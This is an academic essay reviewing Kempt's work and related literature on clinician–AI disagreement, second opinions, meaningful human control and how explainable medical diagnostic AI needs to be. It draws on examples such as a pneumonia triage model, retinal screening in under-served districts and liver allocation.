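Physicians probably make the same errors as a diagnostic AI fairly often. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a randomized simulation in which an AI also ran in the background of unassisted consultations, hidden from the physicians. The AI was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and in 19 (40%) the physician's first diagnosis matched its wrong one. When physicians could see the AI's suggestions, they matched 29 of 51 wrong ones (57%), though the difference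 between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the invented example, the physician shares 15% of the AI's errors in the first column and 60% in the second. The comparison is rough, because the physicians in the simulation may have been wrong more than 15% of the time. Still, these were open diagnoses with many possible wrong answers, so coincidence alone would rarely produce a match.

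Patients tend to reason as Kempt and Nagel do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that people who used chatbots for self-diagnosis often took agreement between the AI and a doctor as independent confirmation, and that some consulted another physician when the two differed. Their confidence in that agreement may be misplaced if the chatbot and the doctor tend to make the same errors.

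The *Journal of Medical Ethics* also published a reply titled *Are physicians requesting a second opinion really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic?* The doubt is reasonable, since a patient may take a scan to two doctors who never speak to each other, and a physician who asks a colleague to glance at an X-ray often just wants a yes or no. Kempt and Nagel can answer that a colleague would have to give reasons if asked, even if nobody usually asks. This preserves a difference between doctors and software but makes it smaller. If doctors often accept unexplained opinions from one another, it is harder to reject a machine's opinion only because it is unexplained.

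Whether the rule saves work also depends on how many second opinions doctors already request. Suppose the physician in the example used to request one for 100 of the 1,000 patients. If the hospital ran the AI only on those 100, most would no longer need a second doctor. If it ran the AI on all 1,000, human second opinions would rise to 220, or to 130 if the physician and the AI shared errors.

### Resolving the conflict without a second doctor

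Physicians often settle such conflicts themselves. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, clinicians ranging from junior residents to professors made an initial diagnosis from images of the ear and a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation. The initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians then accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases (79.2%) and were right in 379 of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors accepted it less often (65.8%) than senior residents (84.0%).

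Under the rule of disagreement, 38% of these assessments would have gone to another doctor. The clinicians, deciding alone, were right in 412 of the 499 conflicts (83%), so the second doctor would have had to do better than that to improve accuracy. This is a hard case for the rule, because the AI was much better at the task than most of its users. The clinicians were also reading stored images, with no patient to examine or answer to. In 33 assessments, clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it.

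Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue against any standard procedure for handling disagreements between doctors and AI. In their example, an imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of intestinal bleeding. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. Deferring to the AI would neglect what Parker has learned from the patient, while overruling the AI would waste what it can contribute. A second human opinion takes time that a patient with a clot may not have. The second doctor might also suggest a third treatment, and even if the two doctors explain their reasoning well to each other, the conflict with the AI remains.

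Pozzi and colleagues would rather Parker find out why the AI disagrees. The AI may lack evidence that Parker has, or the two may weigh the risk of bleeding differently. Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither of them first proposed. Pozzi and colleagues also repeat the earlier objection about agreement, and call it "false confirmation" when clinician and AI agree but are both wrong.

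Part of this criticism concerns a rule Kempt and Nagel didn't propose. They wrote about diagnosis, and Parker's diagnosis matches the system's. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment, where there are more than two options and the patient's wishes matter more. The objection about delay applies to urgent diagnoses as well, but an exception for emergencies would answer it. Without any procedure, though, each physician has to decide alone whether a conflict warrants a colleague's time, and a junior doctor on a night shift may find it easier to accept the AI's answer.

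### Meaningful disagreement

The rule of disagreement applies whatever causes the conflict. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) distinguish three causes in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, using the example of a physician who checks three patients for breast cancer with a decision support system (DSS).

For the first patient, the physician copies wrong information about earlier cancer treatment from the file and plans a first-time treatment, while the software correctly refers to the earlier treatment. The physician's error is a *mistake*. The second patient feels well, but the software misreads the images and reports a very late stage of cancer, which is a *malfunction*. For the third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the software finds an early stage. Neither has made an identifiable error, and the physician can see how the software might have reached its result. Kempt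 and colleagues call only this third case a *disagreement*.

When the conflict comes from a mistake or a malfunction, the remedy is to follow the side that made no error. But the physician has to know which kind of conflict it is, and can't tell from the disagreement alone. The second patient's good health makes the malfunction clear, but a subtler misreading would look just like the third case.

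Kempt and colleagues base their standard for disagreements on meaningful human control, the principle that people, not computers, should ultimately control important decisions and so be morally responsible for them. Pozzi and colleagues note that the principle comes from debates about automated weapons. Braun and colleagues applied it to clinical software, which they sorted by how much control people keep over it. Kempt and colleagues concentrate on systems that diagnose largely on their own but leave the decision to a physician. If the physician only confirms or rejects the system's suggestion, that control may be merely formal. Physicians might stop proposing rare diseases, because it is worse to be wrong after disagreeing with the machine than to be wrong alone, or they might wait for the machine's diagnosis and agree with it.

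To keep real control, a physician must be able to disagree meaningfully with the software. Between people, this requires both sides to be reasonable and able to explain themselves, since a diagnosis can't be discussed with someone who refuses to justify it. A **meaningful disagreement** with software is one in which the physician understands the system's suggestion well enough to see it as an assessment of the evidence. The physician may then make the final decision, and has what Kempt and colleagues call a "prerogative to be wrong". They still need reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, just as they would with a colleague's.

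In their conclusion, Kempt and colleagues write that this avoids shifting the burden of justification towards physicians. But earlier in the paper they accept that the burden does shift, on ethical rather than epistemic grounds. They mean that physicians owe reasons because they are responsible for the patient, not because the machine has more authority. This is a better basis for demanding reasons, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

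The standard is also hard to reconcile with the rule of disagreement. Kempt and Nagel hold that interpreting a system's output doesn't provide the kind of reasons a peer can give, and they refer every conflict to another doctor. In the paper with Heilinger, such an interpretation is enough for a meaningful disagreement, and the physician may decide alone. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the rule only to systems that physicians can't interpret and let physicians settle conflicts with interpretable systems themselves.

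Kempt and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame. If two physicians reach the same wrong diagnosis and only one consulted a decision support system, both are responsible, because responsibility is part of a physician's role. But the one who consulted the system did more to get the diagnosis right and deserves less blame. The patient therefore has someone who must answer for the error even if nobody acted badly. Kempt and colleagues also suggest that a physician deserves less blame for an error when the software agreed. That is plausible, but it gives physicians another reason to go along with the software, and meaningful disagreement was meant to relieve that pressure.

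### Placebos and medical necessity

A system that takes over a colleague's task also changes what physicians have to justify. The papers on second opinions and disagreement therefore cover all three of the dissertation's levels: assistance, replacement and the effect on medical practice. Kempt sets limits on other uses in two of the dissertation's later papers.

In one paper, Kempt asks whether physicians may use diagnostic AI as a placebo. A worried patient might, for instance, feel better after an impressive machine has examined them, even if the examination adds nothing medically. Kempt distinguishes seven kinds of tools that can produce placebo effects and argues that placebos are permissible because of the close relationship of trust between doctor and patient, which creates a "normative entanglement" between them. An AI can't take the doctor's place in this relationship, so it may serve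 as a placebo only within treatment by a doctor whom the patient trusts. This argument wouldn't justify using a stand-alone diagnostic app as a placebo, even if its users felt much better.

The other paper is about whether an AI should judge that an intervention is medically necessary. "Medically necessary" can mean that the intervention is needed to reach a medical goal, or that it belongs to the minimum of care that a society owes its members. Kempt concentrates on the first meaning, which looks more like a technical question, but he still doubts that an AI should make the judgment. An operation is always necessary for some goal, such as walking without pain or returning to heavy work, and which goals count depends on social and moral agreement. This is a good reason not to let an AI choose the goals, but a weaker reason not to let it estimate whether an operation would achieve a goal that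 the patient and doctor have already chosen.

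## Whether AI must be explainable

Most of the trouble between physicians and diagnostic software arises because the software gives no reasons, so an obvious remedy is to allow only explainable software. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) ask how much explanation medicine should demand, and whether it demands more of machines than of doctors. Deep learning systems are the hardest to explain because they turn a scan into a diagnosis using a huge number of internal settings adjusted during training. Engineers can read every setting and still be unable to say why the system diagnosed cancer from a particular scan.

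### What explanations are good for

Kempt and colleagues distinguish four goods that explanations are supposed to provide. The *preconditional* good is that experts understand their own tools. Hospitals already work without any one person having all of this knowledge, since a radiologist who diagnoses from MRI images may be unable to explain the scanner and can leave that to an operator who knows how it works but can't diagnose. The *instrumental* good is that developers who understand a system can find its faults and adapt it to new conditions. For example, eye-scanning software that did well in the laboratory had trouble in practice, where even the indoor lighting affected it.

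The *conditional* good concerns informed consent and responsibility. Few patients ask how a scanner works, but somebody could tell them if they did, and physicians should be able to say how they used a machine's result in their own decision. The *democratic* good is that the public can debate a system when it knows which data went into it and how the developers trained it. This matters because medicine has a history of racial and gender bias, and its records are likely to reflect that bias.

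### Measured against doctors

Kempt and colleagues defend relative explainability, which compares the AI with the people who would otherwise make the decision. The absolute view, by contrast, requires AI to be explainable whatever the alternatives are.

In an ideal diagnosis, a doctor deduces the disease from the symptoms by known causal rules. Working doctors often lack the time or evidence for this, so they use heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the information. An emergency doctor might check three signs in a patient with chest pain and decide from those alone. If asked for a justification, the doctor can explain why these were the right signs to check, but as Kempt and colleagues point out, this explains the procedure and not the diagnosis itself. Medicine accepts such shortcuts because they are fast and reliable enough. Requiring AI to reproduce the ideal deduction would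 therefore be a double standard, since doctors rarely manage it either.

Kempt and colleagues distinguish AI from the rules of thumb that doctors use. Doctors choose their heuristics and can drop one when the result looks wrong, which is why they can take responsibility for using it. Diagnostic software often produces the data that the doctor starts from, so the doctor may be unable to opt out of using it. Kempt and colleagues think this difference justifies holding AI to a higher standard, and that doing so is therefore not a double standard.

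How far this argument applies depends on how a hospital uses the software. Under the rule of disagreement, the physician diagnoses first and a colleague helps with any conflict, so the physician does have a way to resolve it. Kempt is blunter in the dissertation's abstract than in the paper, writing that, on the relative view, one can't make higher demands of AI diagnoses at all. The two are consistent only if the extra demand is for proven performance, and AI diagnoses need to be explained only as well as doctors can explain their own.

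### Certified risk and an interpreting physician

The paper proposes replacing explainability with certifiability and interpretability. A system is certifiable if tests show that it is accurate and reliable enough. Kempt and colleagues model this on the approval of medicines. Regulators approve a drug mainly on its observed effects, even if nobody fully understands the chemistry, and patients can read about the risks in the package insert. Kempt and colleagues would apply the same approach to diagnostic AI and wouldn't certify a system that can't be said to outperform humans.

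A system is interpretable if it gives physicians enough information to make sense of a result and convey it to the patient. Interpretability is not enough without testing, because people can read anything into the output of an untested machine. Testing is not enough by itself either, since a well-tested machine may still produce results that are of little use to a particular patient.

An example in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams 2023) shows a weakness in the comparison with medicines. Adams imagines a hospital using a model, adapted from a well-known real one, to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model has learned that patients with asthma are less likely to die. This was true in its training data, but only because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model would send home the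 people who most needed treatment.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because the asthma patients in those records also survived. Certification would have to work like a drug trial, with doctors acting on the model's advice and researchers following the patients. Someone who could see that the model treated asthma as a good sign would notice the problem much sooner, without putting anyone at risk. Certification is a poor substitute for the instrumental good because a test shows how often a system fails but not why. Holm (2023) also argues that validation is not enough and that clinicians need an explanation of why the system produced its output.

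According to the 2024 article *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, clinicians may trust a model too much when its explainability is emphasised, and they seem to become worse at spotting its major errors. This is a reason not to make explanations compulsory, but it is also a problem for Kempt and colleagues, because a physician who interprets the output could become overconfident in the same way.

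### Places with few doctors

The standard of comparison changes where there are hardly any experts. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) observe that developers mostly build medical AI in places with plenty of specialists, where people expect it to be at least as explainable as a specialist's decision. Applying that standard everywhere could keep useful systems out of regions without specialists. They defend a standard of "local relative explainability", and in the dissertation Kempt suggests that communities should set their own standards.

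Suppose a district has nurses but no eye specialist. A nurse photographs the retinas of 1,000 people with diabetes, 50 of whom have damage that will blind them without treatment. Software detects the damage in 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 healthy people, and it can't explain its results. A city hospital might reasonably reject the software, because its specialists can find the damage themselves and point to it in the picture. If the district rejects it, all 50 people will probably go undiagnosed until their sight fails. The software is acceptable when judged against what the nurse could explain about a retina.

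This permits a lower standard of explanation for the poor, but it doesn't justify lower accuracy. The district needs a well-tested system even more than the city does, because nobody there can catch its mistakes. The tests would also have to take place in local clinics. If bad lighting reduced the number of cases found from 45 to 30, 20 people would get a false all-clear instead of five.

It is harder to decide what to tell the 140 people the software flags. The nearest hospital may be a day's journey away, and fewer than a third of them are ill. The double-standards paper relies on a physician to interpret the result for the patient, but the district doesn't have one. The nurse could at least tell people the proportion who are ill, which is the kind of information a package insert gives, but a specialist could say much more about the individual case.

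It is also unclear who would decide for the community. A health ministry and the patients in a remote district may want different things, and people with no other care are hardly free to refuse. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) report in their review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, that the justice paper, which Freyer co-wrote, allows local standards only until access to experts is equal. This condition matters because a government that has bought cheap screening has less reason to train eye doctors.

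A related chapter, *AI-DSS in healthcare and their power over health-insecure collectives*, describes a dilemma. Without global rules for AI, it is harder to help communities that need it, but global rules may subject those communities to a neo-colonial order. The chapter argues that better-off societies must meet the immediate need and also help these communities become independent in healthcare. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubts that universal standards would clearly be an improvement, since their absence leaves room for approaches that suit local conditions.

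### The oracle and the claim to expertise

*(Un)explainable Technology* extends the argument beyond medicine. In the introduction, Kempt imagines an oracle that is never wrong and asks what scrutiny it would face today. The double-standards paper had already used such an oracle, which diagnoses every patient correctly. Doctors would have no practical need to know how it worked, though people would still want to understand it out of curiosity. The example applies less well to real systems because they make mistakes, which gives a doctor a practical reason to ask whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

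In the 2022 paper, Kempt and colleagues thought greater explainability worth striving for whatever its practical use. Kempt is more sceptical in the book and, according to the chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, concludes that explainability has only instrumental value and that insisting on it too rigorously might cause problems. Kempt also argues that the right level of detail depends on what someone wants the explanation for. An engineer looking for a fault and a patient choosing a treatment need different things, so it makes little sense to demand explainability without saying whom it is for.

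In the book, Kempt also rejects a general "right to explanation", the idea that people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them. He instead proposes a "claim to expertise", under which people can have experts act on their behalf. People already rely on experts for much that they can't follow themselves. Someone who doesn't understand their tax bill, for example, can go to a tax adviser without having to learn tax law. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, also uses expertise as a model for how to use opaque AI ethically.

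A good advocate would help many patients more than an explanation that only a statistician could understand. But the claim is worth little where experts are scarce or expensive, as in the district without an eye specialist. To challenge a decision, an advocate must also be able to find out at least what data the system used and how often it fails for similar people.

Kempt applies these ideas to four cases: medical diagnostics, self-driving cars together with autonomous weapons, recommender algorithms, and generative AI. He concludes that none of them has to become more explainable, because transparency, audits or certified risks can make the use of the existing technology responsible. This is most convincing for cars, whose crashes are visible and easy to count, and least convincing for weapons. A person whom a weapon wrongly targets can't call on an expert, and armies have strong reasons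 to keep their records from outside auditors.

### Scarce organs and a principle of explicability

Another reason diagnosis is a favourable case for Kempt is that one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't deprive anyone else of theirs, whereas a donor organ given to one patient can't go to another. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) use the example of liver transplants to argue that AI has to be explainable when it helps to distribute scarce medical resources. They are responding to the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that accuracy matters more than explainability and points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked.

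Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters most if justice is about outcomes, since accurate predictions help direct livers to where they do the most good. But they argue that justice is also about procedure. A patient who doesn't get a liver can ask whether the decision was free of bias and who is accountable for it, and knowing that the system is usually right doesn't answer either question. They add that accuracy and explainability don't always conflict, because some medical systems have achieved satisfactory levels of both.

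A defender of opaque systems could say that a hospital can explain its rule, such as giving the liver to the patient most likely to die without it, even if it can't explain the software's estimate of that risk. In 2025, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* made a similar rebuttal, that health justice requires good reasons for decisions and chances to challenge them, and that tools can meet this requirement without being explainable. This rebuttal works as long as nobody disputes the estimate. If the software puts a patient's risk too low, as the pneumonia model did with asthma, the patient has to challenge the estimate itself. An audit might show that the software underestimates risk for a whole group but could easily miss an error about one unusual patient.

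In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that concern for outcomes, and not only for fair procedure, favours explainability for many current systems. But Buijsman holds that what ultimately matters is that people can explain decisions, which they can do even with the help of an opaque system if it has the right role. Kempt could accept the second point, and the rule of disagreement is one attempt to define such a role.

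Adams defends explainability more generally. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had proposed adding a principle of explicability for AI to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Critics say the four principles already require whatever explanation patients need, so a fifth is superfluous. Adams replies that a principle can connect moral theory to decisions in the clinic without being an ultimate end, and that explicability does so by making it possible to follow the other four. Kempt could agree that explanations are a means to other goods and still argue that certification is often a better means.

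Adams also challenges the comparison with doctors. Even when doctors can't explain a decision themselves, their social environment can explain it, for instance through their training or the habits of their hospital. Adams argues that accepting only the reasons decision-makers themselves can give would be a new double standard. However, the error in the pneumonia model has a social explanation too, because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively. An AI system's history can therefore explain some of its behaviour, if its makers disclose where the data came from. Kempt and colleagues ask for this kind of openness under the democratic good.

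### Where the published arguments stand

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt found 44 papers published from 2016 onwards that take a reasoned position on whether AI decision support in healthcare must be explainable. Of these, 27 deny a general requirement and 17 affirm it. Three of the 17 accept only models simple enough to be explainable by design. These three agree with many opponents of a requirement that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are unreliable, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

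The majority is not fully united, since ten of its 27 papers say that the answer depends on the context. In one of those ten, Rueda and colleagues demand explainability for allocating scarce resources. Three of the 27 papers are Kempt's. His papers on second opinions and on meaningful disagreement are included because they deal with responsibility without requiring explainable software, and his justice paper is one of the ten.

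The double-standards paper addresses the question most directly, but it isn't among the 44 papers in the review, and Freyer and colleagues cite it only for terminology. They class the papers on second opinions and disagreement under "absolute" standards, meaning standards that apply in every context. The standard in these two papers is transparency about risks and benefits, so the classification is consistent with Kempt's argument against absolute explainability.

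Freyer and colleagues recommend research that compares how opaque doctors and AI systems are. Kempt's argument depends on such evidence, because relative explainability holds AI to the standard of what doctors can explain in practice. The result could also matter for the law. Freyer and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring medical AI either to be explainable by design or to come with added explanation methods. But the passages they quote require that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly and understand its capacities and limitations. A certified system whose results a physician interprets could arguably satisfy that wording.
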